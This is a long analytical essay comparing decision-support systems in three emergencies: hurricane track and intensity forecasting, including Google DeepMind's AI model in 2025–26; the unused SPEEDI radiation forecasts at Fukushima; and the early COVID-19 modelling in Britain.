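For the 2025 Atlantic season, the average error at 48 hours was 53.4 nautical miles for the official forecasts and 190.6 for CLIPER5. The skill was therefore 100 × (190.6 − 53.4) / 190.6, or 72 per cent.

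Some critics argue that CLIPER5 is a poor measure of how difficult a season was to forecast, and that the baseline should be a consensus of models. The Center's staff tested the first claim with data from 1990 to 2009. CLIPER5's errors explained 67 per cent of the year-to-year variation in official errors at 24 hours, but only 23 per cent at five days. CLIPER5 is therefore a reasonable guide to difficulty at short range but a weak one at long range.

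The official forecast can be compared with CLIPER5 to measure how much the whole system adds to simple rules, or with a consensus to measure how much the forecasters add to their models. On the 2025 storms where both the official forecast and the corrected consensus were available, the official error was about 6 per cent smaller at 48 hours and about 4 per cent larger at five days. Most of the 72 per cent therefore came from the models and the data, although comparing errors does not measure what forecasters contribute by keeping the forecast steady.

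The Center evaluates its own forecasts against the best track, which its staff also produce. But outsiders can check much of this work, and former forecasters and university researchers publish their own scores during the season.

### The results for 2025

Atlantic track forecasts in 2025 had an average error of 20 nautical miles at 12 hours, rising to 162 at five days. Errors were below the average of the previous five years at every lead time. Skill, measured against the CLIPER5 baseline, was 52 per cent at 12 hours, peaked at 72 per cent at 48 and 60 hours, and was 63 per cent at five days. It rises at first because CLIPER5's errors grow faster than those of the official forecast.

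Cangialosi and colleagues report that over the past couple of decades, errors have fallen by about 75 per cent for forecasts one to three days ahead and by 60 to 70 per cent for those four and five days ahead. Progress has been less steady in the eastern Pacific, where the five-year average of track errors had levelled off before 2025. That year, the Center set records for accuracy there at every lead time from one to five days.

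Intensity, the speed of a storm's strongest sustained winds, remains harder to forecast. It is hardest to forecast when a storm strengthens rapidly, which the Center defines as gaining at least 30 knots in 24 hours. The Atlantic had 23 such episodes in 2025, and they accounted for about one forecast in ten, an unusually high share. Hurricane Erin gained 75 knots in a day that year.

At five days, the average intensity error rose to 20.4 knots, from 13.6 over the previous five years, as the storms became harder to predict. The error of the intensity baseline, a simple rule that works much like CLIPER5, almost doubled from 19.9 knots to 37.8. The forecasters' skill, which is measured against that baseline, therefore rose from 32 per cent to 46 per cent.

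Intensity forecasts have improved too. In *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), Michael Brennan, the Center's director, says that intensity errors are about half what they were at the time of Hurricane Katrina in 2005. But in 2025 forecasters still underestimated how strong Hurricane Erick would become before it struck southern Mexico.

### A new AI model joins the forecast

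Google DeepMind introduced an AI hurricane model in June 2025. Conventional models use supercomputers to solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere. AI weather models also start with current conditions, but they predict what happens next using patterns learned from decades of past weather. They run much faster, so forecasters can look at many more possible outcomes.

The Center already had a procedure for unfamiliar models. NOAA describes an agreement under which Google supplies forecasts in near real time and NOAA's staff evaluate them and report back. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett explains that staff and partners first checked the new AI models against past results, and forecasters then began to use them as guidance during the season as they gained experience.

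After the season, Cangialosi and colleagues scored the DeepMind model and its rivals on the same set of forecasts. The table gives average Atlantic track errors for 2025 in nautical miles. The official figures differ slightly from those above because the comparison leaves out every forecast for which any model was missing, including all forecasts for the season's first two storms.

| Forecast | 12 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours | 96 hours | 120 hours |
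|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 20.4 | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 19.6 | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
| Corrected consensus | 20.5 | 31.3 | 52.5 | 87.4 | 118.4 | 162.4 |
| European global model | 22.4 | 37.8 | 65.2 | 102.7 | 126.2 | 174.5 |
| American global model (GFS) | 26.8 | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 221.3 | 362.3 |
| CLIPER5 baseline | 41.0 | 88.8 | 191.0 | 293.5 | 377.2 | 428.8 |

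Cangialosi and colleagues write that DeepMind's model "slightly outperformed" the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours. That description is modest, because the model's errors were 4 per cent smaller at 12 hours but 15 to 18 per cent smaller from one to three days. At five days the official forecast was a little better, though the sample was only 59 forecasts. In the eastern Pacific, the AI model beat the official forecast from two to five days, by as much as 27 per cent. Hogsett's statement that the official forecast surpasses any individual model was therefore not true of track forecasts in 2025.

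The GFS's five-day skill for the season, calculated from the table, was under 16 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for the official forecast. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reports in WPLG Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) that the model's five-day error was the highest in 20 years. For Hurricane Melissa, it repeatedly predicted a turn out to sea that never happened.

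When the GFS has a bad year, the official forecast usually does too, because the Center's forecasters rely heavily on that model. Lowry argues that DeepMind's model probably prevented this in 2025. He may well be right about the shorter lead times, but the European model and the corrected consensus also did far better than the GFS at four and five days. Forecasters had several independent sources and recent scores for each, so they could see early in the season which one to discount.

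Forecasters used this freedom during Hurricane Melissa. Five days before Melissa struck Jamaica, when it was still a tropical storm with 40-knot winds, the Center predicted that it would arrive as a Category 4 hurricane, the second-highest category. The track predicted four days ahead was off by only 11 nautical miles. Jamaica then had nearly three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall. According to WUSF (2025), forecasters cited the DeepMind model in many of their published discussions of the storm, and Lowry writes that it gave them the confidence to issue unusually aggressive forecasts.

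The AI model has continued to lead in forecasting storm tracks in 2026. Using figures compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, Lowry reported that by 6 September the model's five-day track errors across the Atlantic and Pacific were as much as 30 per cent smaller than the official forecast's. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, and the corrected consensus was the most accurate on intensity. These results are preliminary because the Center scores each season only after finishing the best tracks.

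In October Hurricane Isaias struck near Destin, Florida. Conventional models had at first forecast a track towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model forecast one towards the Florida Panhandle. Lowry (2026) reports in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days ahead, whereas the main physics-based ensembles were late by a day or more. Brennan told Meszaros that the Center's own forecast was better on the storm's strength. The Atlantic evidence for 2026 is limited because Isaias was the year's only Atlantic hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026).

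When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's AI model had much smaller track errors than the official forecast, but its predicted track initially shifted far more. Forecasters also cannot yet explain why the model is right when it is. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that this makes meteorologists "a little uncomfortable".

This episode offers evidence both for and against preparing early. Within one season, Google's engineers produced a model that outperformed those developed over decades of public work, so an agency that had put off investing in conventional track models would have lost less than it might have feared. But the engineers trained it on decades of weather data and 45 years of cyclone records, which nobody could have collected from scratch in 2025. The Center could also judge the model quickly because it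 already had a baseline, other models to compare it with and an agreed scoring method. Its forecasters issued 538 forecasts in two ocean basins that year, and AI emergencies may not provide as many events to score.

### What a good forecast is worth

Verification reports measure forecast errors in miles and knots. Estimating how many lives or dollars a smaller error saves is much harder, because a forecast has value only if somebody acts differently as a result.

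According to Reinhart's preliminary figures, Melissa killed 93 people across the Caribbean, including 45 in Jamaica, where it did $8.8 billion of damage. These figures do not show whether the forecast succeeded. Estimating its value would require knowing how many people would have died with one day's notice instead of three. A researcher might compare similar storms that forecasters predicted well and badly, but would have to allow for differences in housing, wealth and terrain. The estimate would also have to include the cost of evacuating places that the storm missed. NOAA's administrator said that the agency's 2026 warnings had provided what people needed to protect lives and property, but he offered no such comparison.

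Hurricane Katrina is a well-known case of a good forecast followed by a failed response. It made landfall in Louisiana on the morning of 29 August 2005. More than two days earlier, the National Hurricane Center had predicted a track close to New Orleans. Its director also telephoned state and city leaders to warn them, but the mayor did not order a mandatory evacuation until the morning of 28 August, less than a day before landfall.

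Most residents of New Orleans left, but tens of thousands remained, many of them without cars. Floodwalls and levees then failed and most of the city flooded. More than a thousand people died, and survivors waited for days in the Superdome and the convention centre while federal, state and local officials struggled to organise help. Officials had prepared to some extent by rehearsing a similar disaster the year before.

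The data, models, forecasters and channel to decision-makers had all worked. A more accurate forecast could not have strengthened the floodwalls or provided buses and drivers. But the forecast did give many of the more than one million people who left the region before the storm more time to leave.

### Upkeep

Standing capacity can also decay. In 2025 the US government cut several hundred jobs at the National Weather Service, and some of its offices launched fewer of the weather balloons that collect data for forecast models. Some observers suspected that missing data contributed to the GFS's poor performance. Lowry doubted this because the same gaps should have harmed other global models, and the European one did reasonably well.

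The official track forecasts were more accurate than usual in the year of the cuts, so their accuracy shows no sign of damage. This is only weak evidence that the cuts did no harm, because better models can hide the loss of observations for a time, and one season has too few storms to separate the two effects. An agency that judged its upkeep only by the previous year's forecast accuracy might notice a problem too late to fix it before the next bad season.

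The Center also lost Hogsett, who had led its work on bringing in AI models and who launched a weather technology company in June 2026. Lowry's account does not link the departure to the cuts, but the Center must now find or train someone else who knows how to test a new model before forecasters rely on it.

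## Radiation forecasts that went unused at Fukushima

When an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on the afternoon of 11 March 2011, Japan already had a system that used weather data to forecast where the wind would carry radioactive material from a damaged plant. Operators of the System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information (SPEEDI) began hourly forecasts about two hours after the earthquake. The officials who ordered evacuations did not use the forecasts, and some residents left along the path of the fallout.

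### The plan and the missing input

The Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute started designing SPEEDI after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. By 2011 the Nuclear Safety Technology Center ran it for the science ministry. A forecast needs data on the weather, the terrain and the amount of radioactive material escaping from the plant. According to the Japanese government's accident report to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the figure for the amount escaping came from a separate computer network, the Emergency Response Support System, which estimates releases from reactor data.

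According to ICANPS, the government's committee of inquiry, the emergency manual said that the nuclear regulator would pass the release estimate to the science ministry, and SPEEDI's operators would turn it into maps of expected doses. The maps would go to the regulator, the prefecture, an advisory body called the Nuclear Safety Commission, and an emergency centre about five kilometres from the plant, where officials would draft evacuation orders. Under national guidelines, people should stay indoors for a cumulative dose of 10 millisieverts or more, and evacuate for 50. Officials had rehearsed with SPEEDI in Fukushima Prefecture in 2008.

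The release estimate never arrived in 2011. A relay device at the plant lost power a minute after the earthquake. Its building had no emergency generator, and nobody had connected the device to its backup battery. According to ICANPS's *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station*, workers installing the device in November 2010 had found their cable too short, and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had not completed the connection. A longer cable would have made little difference, because the battery might have lasted only two hours and the government's data line also failed that afternoon.

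SPEEDI's operators had a fallback. They assumed that the plant was releasing one becquerel of radioactive material an hour, a minute quantity, and calculated where it would go. The material is too thin to affect the wind, so the results scale in proportion:

concentration at a place = amount released × concentration calculated for one unit

If a unit run shows ten times as much material over one village as over another, that ratio holds however much the reactor releases. The run therefore forecasts a plume's direction and timing, which anyone can check against measurements, but not whether a village will receive 10 millisieverts or almost nothing.

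### The forecasts of 11 to 15 March

The hourly unit runs began with the weather data for 16:00 on 11 March. Over the next four days, the government issued orders for circular areas around the plant, so they applied equally in every direction. ICANPS later compared each order with the unit runs for the hours after it was issued.

| Government order | Where the unit runs sent the plume |
|---|---|
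| 11 March, 21:23: evacuate within 3 km | Out to sea until about 05:00 |
| 12 March, 05:44: evacuate within 10 km | Out to sea until noon, south from 13:00, west from 15:00, north-west to north from 16:00 to 18:00 |
| 12 March, 18:25: evacuate within 20 km | North until 19:00, then mostly out to sea until 10:00 the next day |
| 15 March, 11:00: stay indoors from 20 to 30 km | South-west until noon, west to north-west from 13:00 to 02:00, then south to south-east |

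Officials also requested runs for particular events. On 12 March, as workers prepared to vent gas from Unit 1 to relieve the pressure inside, the regulator asked for a forecast of where the gas would go. It arrived at 13:42. The main release probably began at about 14:30, and at 15:00 the radiation level at Kamihatori, 5.6 kilometres north-west of the plant, reached 1,590 microsieverts an hour. At that rate, a person outdoors would have reached the threshold for staying inside in little more than six hours, although the plume soon passed. The forecast had the direction roughly right more than an hour before the Kamihatori reading.

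Unit 1 exploded at 15:36. The regulator received a radiation forecast for the explosion at 16:49, 11 minutes before radiation rose in the direction of the town of Namie. That was too late to evacuate anyone, but people could still have gone indoors.

The forecasts for 15 March gave much longer warning. Workers heard what sounded like an explosion at about 06:00, and at 06:51 the regulator received a map of where radioactive iodine would settle over the 24 hours from 09:00. It showed contamination north-west of the plant, and contamination reached that area in the evening. The emergency centre had received an earlier map at 02:32, which showed radiation rising south of the plant in the morning and north-west of it later in the day.

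Measurements could not have replaced these forecasts at first. Only one of the prefecture's 24 fixed monitoring posts was still working, according to NAIIC, the commission of inquiry set up by the Japanese parliament. A military helicopter sent to collect a monitoring team on 12 March waited ten minutes and left before the team arrived. The science ministry's monitoring vehicles reached the area on 13 March, but punctures, damaged roads and a lack of fuel kept them from working as planned. Systematic monitoring began only on 15 March.

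### Where the evacuees went

After the order of 05:44 on 12 March, Namie moved its town office to Tsushima, a district in the north-west of the town, more than 20 kilometres from the plant. Many residents went there too. Iwasaki (2013) points out that people from the centre of Namie, near the plant, had moved to a more radioactive area about 30 kilometres away without any information about radiation levels. On 15 March the mayor decided to move them again, to the city of Nihonmatsu.

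The city of Minamisoma, north of the plant, began helping residents leave that same day. One road out passed very close to the reactors, and city staff assumed the earthquake and tsunami had badly damaged the road north to Sendai, so many people took the road north-west through Iitate and Kawamata.

ICANPS wrote in its interim report that many evacuees from both places had unknowingly followed the spread of radioactive material because the government had not published SPEEDI's results. Its final report identified those who set out at around 15:00 on 15 March as the people likely to have travelled with the plume. The unit runs would have given Minamisoma a reason to keep people indoors until the next morning, or to find out whether the Sendai road was open.

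The known radiation doses were mostly low. NAIIC cites an estimate that 0.7 per cent of about 14,000 residents of three relatively contaminated towns and villages received 10 millisieverts or more from external radiation in the first four months. A survey of children's thyroid glands in late March found nobody above the screening level. Sixty patients from hospitals and nursing homes died in March from complications related to the evacuation. Better use of SPEEDI might have spared people some exposure and a great deal of fear, but these figures do not suggest that it would have prevented many deaths from radiation.

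### Why officials did not act on the results

The thresholds in the guidelines were doses, which a unit run does not give, so an official with a map showing a plume over Namie had no rule for turning it into an order. Most organisations that received the hourly runs told ICANPS that they had set them aside because the runs did not show actual radiation levels. The operators followed the Nuclear Safety Commission's own monitoring guidelines when they produced the runs, but Japan had no rule for using these forecasts in an evacuation.

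By 15 March, the regulator had commissioned 45 forecasts based on guesses of how much radioactive material had been released, and by 16 March the science ministry had commissioned 38. The regulator sent an early set to the Prime Minister's Office before dawn on 12 March, with a note that their reliability was low. Cabinet staff filed them as reference material, and nobody reported them to the Prime Minister, Naoto Kan. The Nuclear Safety Commission requested one such forecast and kept the result for internal discussion.

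The earthquake cut the data link to the emergency centre where local officials should have gathered, so SPEEDI's operators faxed maps there by satellite telephone. Most of the officials never came, because they were looking after survivors of the earthquake and tsunami. The building had no filters against radioactive dust, and rising radiation eventually forced its staff to leave. Ministers and advisers in Tokyo took over the evacuation decisions, and most of the affected municipalities learned of the orders from television or other media.

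ICANPS's *Observations and Proposals Regarding Problems Identified through Investigations and Inquiries to Date* found that nobody had decided in advance who would inform the public if the emergency centre failed. On 16 March the science ministry decided that the Nuclear Safety Commission should operate SPEEDI, told the Commission verbally and sent it two operators. The Commission started running the system but did not believe it had taken charge of it.

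Agencies were also slow to share measurements. American aircraft surveyed radiation around the plant from 17 to 20 March, and the regulator and the science ministry received the results at about that time. The Nuclear Safety Commission was responsible for evaluating such data, but nobody had sent it the results by 21 March, when the ministry asked for them to be sent. Doubts about unit runs cannot explain that delay, which suggests that a complete SPEEDI forecast might have been delayed too.

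People planning radiation measurements did use the forecasts. The prefecture's monitoring centre consulted a unit run when planning its work from 12 March. On 15 March, according to a science ministry report, a SPEEDI forecast helped officials send a monitoring team straight to the contaminated area in the north-west. Planners need to know where to look first, which a relative map can show.

### Publication

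From about 17 March the Nuclear Safety Commission worked backwards from the available measurements to estimate the missing input:

estimated release = unit release × (measured dose rate / dose rate calculated for the unit release)

By the morning of 23 March the result suggested that infants outside the evacuation zone, to the north-west and south, could have received thyroid doses above 100 millisieverts, the level at which the guidelines called for iodine tablets. The estimate used data from only three places and assumed that the infants had been outdoors all day. Kan and his advisers decided not to enlarge the zone until they had checked the estimate. The Commission published it that evening, the first SPEEDI result the public saw. The government designated the contaminated areas for evacuation on 22 April and gave residents about a month to leave.

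Foreign officials had seen SPEEDI's output earlier. *21MAR 0031 Speedi Data* (Hinds, 2011), an e-mail from the American embassy in Tokyo, forwarded the hourly run for midnight on 21 March. In mid-April Japanese officials were still planning to withhold the runs based on guessed radiation releases, because those runs might confuse people. Yukio Edano, the Chief Cabinet Secretary, overruled them on 25 April, and all the results were public by 3 May.

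### The inquiries disagree

ICANPS concluded that the unit runs would probably have let towns and residents choose better routes, because they already knew the local roads. A private independent commission and the government's report to the International Atomic Energy Agency also held that officials should have used SPEEDI. NAIIC disagreed, finding that the forecasts were not accurate or reliable enough for drawing evacuation zones without release data, and that some of those involved had known of this weakness before the accident. NAIIC called for better emergency monitoring.

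NAIIC and ICANPS were partly answering different questions. NAIIC was right that unit runs could not settle the boundary of an evacuation zone, because deciding who must leave requires a dose estimate. But ICANPS has the better argument about people who are leaving anyway, since choosing a road and a departure time requires only the plume's likely direction.

Disagreement remains about timing. Each unit run showed where a release in that hour would go, but nobody could predict when a reactor would leak. On the afternoon of 12 March the forecast direction shifted from the sea to the north within about six hours, so a town that moved people out of one plume could have put them in the path of the next. This objection is weaker for the planned venting on 12 March, and for 15 March, when instruments at the plant's main gate had recorded 11,930 microsieverts an hour by 09:00.

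### Scoring the forecasts afterwards

Nobody could properly check the accuracy of the forecasts near the plant until September 2012, when the prefecture published readings from monitoring posts within 30 kilometres. Chino compared these readings with the forecasts in *Verification! Predicted Information Provided from SPEEDI during the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*. The hourly runs reproduced the movement of the main plumes on 12, 15 and 16 March, usually one to three hours late. The runs requested for particular events did better because most of them added up doses or fallout over many hours, which cancelled out timing errors. The forecasts failed on the calm mornings of 12 and 13 March, when the air had no clear direction. For most of 13 and 14 March the plumes went out to sea, where there were no posts to check the forecasts against.

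Chino worked for the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, the successor to the institute that developed SPEEDI, and had an interest in showing that it worked. He also chose which episodes to examine. But the forecasts and readings are public, so others can repeat the comparison. Yamazawa's own analysis, in *Roles and Limitations of Atmospheric Dispersion Calculations*, similarly found the forecasts dependable to within a few hours and 45 degrees. His analysis is not fully independent, since he and Chino had applied SPEEDI to the Chernobyl accident together in 1986.

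An error of 45 degrees is about 24 kilometres at 30 kilometres from the plant. A forecast with that error is accurate enough to choose between a road south and a road north-west, but not to be sure that a road north would be safer than one north-west. Chino and Yamazawa published these margins in 2013. The officials who received SPEEDI's maps in 2011 had only the regulator's note that the maps' reliability was low, whereas a hurricane forecaster can look up past errors before issuing a forecast.

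### What Japan decided

In October 2014 the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which had replaced the old regulator in 2012, sided with the sceptics and decided not to use SPEEDI for evacuation decisions, reasoning that nobody can reliably predict when a reactor will release material or how much. Its revised 2015 guidelines base those decisions on the state of the plant and on measured radiation. People within about five kilometres leave when the reactor reaches a specified condition, before any release. Those between about five and 30 kilometres stay indoors at first, then evacuate within hours if instruments show 500 microsieverts an hour, or move away within about a week if they show 20 microsieverts an hour.

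These thresholds use quantities that officials can observe, which removes the difficulty they faced in 2011. But the thresholds depend on monitoring posts, and the disaster disabled nearly all of those in Fukushima. People in the outer zone may also have to travel after the ground around them is contaminated.

Some prefectures still wanted forecasts, and in 2016 the national government allowed local authorities to use them on their own responsibility. The Science Council of Japan (2023) reviewed efforts since the accident to limit harm from the spread of radioactive material, and judged it still difficult to say that anyone had found a solution.

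## Epidemic modelling in the first months of COVID-19

When COVID-19 reached Britain in early 2020, it already had several university groups that modelled epidemics, a committee that passed their results to government, and computer code for simulating an influenza pandemic. But Britain had no adequate system for tracking a new virus and no plan for holding down its spread for months. Researchers had a usable estimate of how deadly the disease was by 10 February, six weeks before the national lockdown of 23 March.

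### What was old and what was new

The largest modelling group was at Imperial College London. Neil Ferguson, a mathematical epidemiologist, founded its centre for outbreak modelling in 2007 with about 50 people, and by 2020 it had more than 150 staff and students. The most detailed account of its work is Ferguson's *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023), written for the public inquiry into the pandemic. He was defending his own team, but he also listed its errors and cited emails and minutes from the time.

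The modellers advised the government through the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which the government convenes in a crisis. Officials had developed SAGE from an ad hoc group of scientists that David King, then the government's chief scientific adviser, assembled during the 2001 epidemic of foot-and-mouth disease in British livestock. That group, which included Ferguson, had often discussed how to carry out policies. SAGE had the narrower role of giving scientific advice and leaving policy to ministers and their departments.

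SPI-M-O, the modelling committee that reported to SAGE, was also improvised at first, then kept and reused. It began in 2005 as an ad hoc group for influenza planning and first worked through a real pandemic in 2009, when it had fewer than 12 members from four institutions.

Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on political decisions, found that the design of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) did not suit an emergency as broad or as long as COVID-19. SAGE first met about the virus on 22 January 2020 and held 105 meetings over the next two years, with contributions from more than 350 scientists.

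Imperial's staff had to switch to COVID-19 work quickly. Only five people worked on the first analysis in January, which estimated the size of the outbreak in Wuhan. They divided the number of cases found abroad by the probability that an infected person would have taken an international flight. Three cases abroad implied about 1,700 in Wuhan, at a time when China had reported 41. By mid-March about 80 staff and students were working on COVID-19. Steven Riley, one of the Imperial researchers, described the team's growth in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 17 October 2023* (2023).

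The table sorts the British response by the seven components of decision-support capacity.

| Component | In place before 2020 | Made or changed in early 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Data stream | Surveillance of influenza through family doctors and hospitals | COVID-19 sampling from late February, daily hospital counts from mid-March |
| Model | Influenza simulation code and general software for tracking epidemics | Severity estimates, hospital demand, a new model for routine use |
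| Trained people | University groups and a small team in the public health agency | Dozens of researchers moved from other diseases |
| Formats and scoring | Written consensus statements from the modelling committee | Combined estimates from several models, from about May |
| Decision threshold | No agreed limit on how far demand could exceed hospital capacity | A limit that emerged around 13 March |
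| Channel | SAGE and its modelling committee | Many new subgroups and direct contact with hospital planners |
| Trust | Working relationships from earlier epidemics | Confidence in estimates for a new disease |

### The reproduction number and the infection fatality ratio

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people to whom one infected person passes the disease. If R is 2, ten infections lead to 20 and then to 40. If R is 0.5, ten lead to five, and the epidemic shrinks. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the value at the start, when nobody is immune and nobody has taken precautions. To stop an epidemic from growing, people must bring R down to 1, which means preventing this share of transmission:

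share to prevent = 1 − 1/R0

To stop an epidemic from growing, control measures must prevent half of all transmission if R0 is 2, and three-quarters if it is 4. On 25 January the Imperial team published an estimate that R0 was most likely between 2 and 3. The British government had received it two days earlier.

R measures how fast a disease spreads, not how deadly it is. The infection fatality ratio is the share of all infected people, including those who never feel ill, who die. The case fatality ratio covers only people with symptoms, and in practice often only those whom doctors have identified. If ten people die among 100 known cases, while another 900 infections go unnoticed, the case fatality ratio is 10 per cent but the infection fatality ratio is 1 per cent. A government needs the infection fatality ratio to estimate how many people an epidemic could kill.

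### From evacuation flights to 500,000 deaths

The Imperial team assumed that China was counting nearly all its COVID-19 deaths, because doctors there gave priority to testing the severely ill. Infections were much harder to count. Between 29 January and 8 February, 12 flights took foreign citizens home from Wuhan, and health officials tested everyone on board, with or without symptoms. The first estimate, in *Report 4*, used four of these flights and suggested that about 1 per cent of Wuhan's population had the virus when the outbreak there peaked in late January.

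A rough calculation shows how the researchers could estimate daily infections from the share of people infected. If 1 per cent of Wuhan's roughly 11 million people were infected, that would be 110,000 people. If an infected person tests positive for 14 days, about 110,000 / 14, or nearly 8,000 people, must have been catching the virus every day. Wuhan was reporting far fewer cases. The researchers concluded that the official figures included only about one infection in 19.

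The other number they needed was the case fatality ratio. On 23 January a World Health Organization committee had reported that 4 per cent of Chinese cases were dying. This was a crude figure, since many recent patients were still ill and some of them would die later. The Imperial team corrected for the delay and arrived at 18 per cent. Combining the two numbers gives:

infection fatality ratio ≈ 18% / 19 ≈ 0.9%

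The estimate was uncertain. The team thought that between one in 10 and one in 35 infections had been counted, which by the same division gives a fatality ratio of 1.8 to 0.5 per cent. With more data, the researchers lowered their estimate for China to 0.7 per cent by early March. They then adjusted it for Britain's older population, which raised it back to 0.9 per cent, with a range of 0.4 to 1.4.

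Nobody in Britain was likely to be immune to a new virus. With an R0 of 2.5 or more, at least 80 per cent of people would catch it if nobody did anything to stop it, and Ferguson notes that any of the modelling committee's models would have given that result. Britain had about 67 million people, so the expected number of deaths was:

67 million × 0.80 × 0.009 ≈ 480,000

This calculation produced the figure of roughly 500,000 deaths. With a fatality ratio of 0.1 per cent, it would have produced about 50,000, and merely slowing the epidemic would have been a more realistic policy.

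Later studies of Britain's first wave used blood tests to estimate how many people had caught the virus. They estimated that about 0.9 to 1.6 per cent of infected people died, depending partly on whether they included deaths in care homes. Ferguson describes these estimates as broadly compatible with his team's range. Three of those he lists were slightly above the top of that range, so if his team's early figure was wrong, it was probably too low.

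### How the estimate moved through government

SAGE and the modelling committee discussed the fatality ratio in the week of 10 February. Some members doubted that the estimate was reliable or would apply to Britain, and some were reluctant to depend on one research group. On 17 February the committee said in a written statement that the ratio was difficult to estimate, and gave no figure.

SAGE first accepted 1 per cent for health-service planning on 26 February, although another passage in Ferguson's statement gives the date as 27 February. On Sunday 1 March, scientists and hospital planners met at Imperial for about three hours to agree the remaining assumptions, including how many infected people would need a hospital bed. SAGE approved these assumptions in stages between 3 and 10 March.

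The first stage of this process took 16 days. If infections double every four days, the number grows over that time by a factor of:

2^(16/4) = 2^4 = 16

Over the 29 days from 10 February to 10 March, the factor is about 150. These figures illustrate how fast the disease spread, but they do not measure how much harm the delay caused. Travellers were still bringing many infections into Britain in February, so the epidemic there may not have followed a single curve. Approving a planning figure sooner would also have led to earlier restrictions, such as pub closures, only if ministers had acted on it.

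Officials had known Ferguson's team for years, but they still wanted confirmation of its startling estimate of a new disease's fatality rate. The committee quoted a range of 0.5 to 1 per cent only after the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine had separately estimated 0.5 per cent from an outbreak on the cruise ship *Diamond Princess*. It was reasonable to want a second estimate, but officials could have used the wait to prepare in case the first was right.

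The modellers also lacked a decision threshold. Graham Medley, who chaired the modelling committee, told the Inquiry that the government had not shared its policies with the modellers or told them what it would count as success, openDemocracy reported. On 3 March a summary paper for SAGE noted that demand for hospital beds would greatly exceed supply in the worst case, even with the measures then under discussion. Ten days later Ferguson asked the health-service representatives at SAGE whether hospitals could cope with any of those scenarios. They said no, which he had not heard them say at a SAGE meeting before. If ministers had decided in February that they would not let hospitals be overwhelmed, the 3 March paper could have triggered a change of policy.

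### The missing case data

Until late February, Britain mainly tested people who had symptoms and had recently travelled from an affected area, so it could hardly detect the virus spreading within the country. These testing rules almost guaranteed the result recorded in SAGE's minutes for 11 February, that all eight British cases had caught the virus abroad.

On 25 February Public Health England, the national public health agency, began sampling patients through a network of family doctors and eight intensive care units. Both groups had monitored influenza before the pandemic, so the agency could start quickly. It had much more trouble organising the results. The university modellers received their first detailed list of cases on 6 March, and it contained 116 of the 164 cases reported by then. On 12 March Ferguson sent some of his staff to help, and they described chaos when they returned.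 The 13 March list had 745 cases, with travel history for only 224 of them.

The modellers began receiving daily counts from hospitals on 16 March. The list of 6 March had included three hospital patients with no link to travel. On 21 March hospitals reported 2,156 COVID-19 patients, about 700 times as many. Ferguson estimates that the epidemic had grown about 16-fold in that time. The remaining factor of about 45 reflects patients the earlier system had missed. He also estimates that Britain's epidemic was about two weeks further along than the data of 11 March had indicated.

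Before these counts arrived, Ferguson and John Edmunds of the London School had used deaths as a rough substitute. If 1 per cent of infected people die, one death implies about 100 infections some two weeks earlier, which would since have grown perhaps tenfold, to 1,000. SAGE used this reasoning when it stated on 10 March that Britain might have 5,000 to 10,000 cases. That estimate was almost certainly far too low, because hospitals had probably failed to identify many of the deaths.

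### Report 9

On 16 March Ferguson's team published *Report 9*, which compared ways of reducing deaths and demand for hospital beds. The team used CovidSim, a simulation Ferguson had developed from his earlier influenza code. It divides a country into squares one kilometre across, fills them with simulated people, and assigns each person to a household and to a school, university or workplace. The virus then spreads through these groups and through chance contacts. The researchers could test school closures, for example, by removing the contacts that take place in schools.

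Imperial researchers had used the older code between 2004 and 2008 to study how to reduce the impact of an influenza pandemic. The code calculated infections but not hospital admissions or deaths, so in early 2020 they had to add the probability of needing a hospital bed at each age and the length of stay.

*Report 9* distinguished two strategies. Mitigation slows an epidemic but leaves R above 1, so the virus keeps spreading until enough people are immune. Suppression pushes R below 1, so infections fall, but they can rise again when restrictions end because most people are still susceptible. If R0 is 2.5, for example, preventing 40 per cent of transmission lowers R to 1.5, which is mitigation, while preventing 70 per cent lowers it to 0.75, which is suppression.

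The model projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if no action was taken. Under the mitigation package, people with symptoms and their households would stay at home, and people over 70 would cut their contacts by 75 per cent. This roughly halved the projected deaths, to about 250,000, but demand for intensive care still peaked at several times the number of beds. The strictest suppression package closed schools and universities, kept affected households at home, and cut everyone's social contacts by 75 per cent and workplace contacts by 25 per cent. The team concluded that suppression was the only viable strategy.

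These were scenarios, so the lower death toll that followed does not refute them. But several of the assumptions can be checked against later evidence in Ferguson's statement.

| Assumption in *Report 9* | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| R0 between 2 and 2.6 | About 2.8 to 3 in mid-March |
| 4.4 per cent of infected people need hospital | About 3 per cent |
| Patients stay in intensive care for 10 days | Stays were substantially shorter |
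| Children catch the virus as easily as adults | Children under 14 caught the first variant less easily |
| All severely ill people go to hospital | Many died in care homes, and more than 3,000 in private homes |
| Great Britain had 20 deaths by 14 March | The epidemic was much further advanced |

Some of these errors offset each other. The suppression scenarios overestimated the peak number of intensive care patients, but underestimated deaths in the first wave because Britain acted later than in any of them. None of the errors was large enough to make mitigation viable. Deaths in the model rise in proportion to the fatality ratio, and Ferguson calculates that hospitals would have been overwhelmed even at a ratio of 0.3 per cent.

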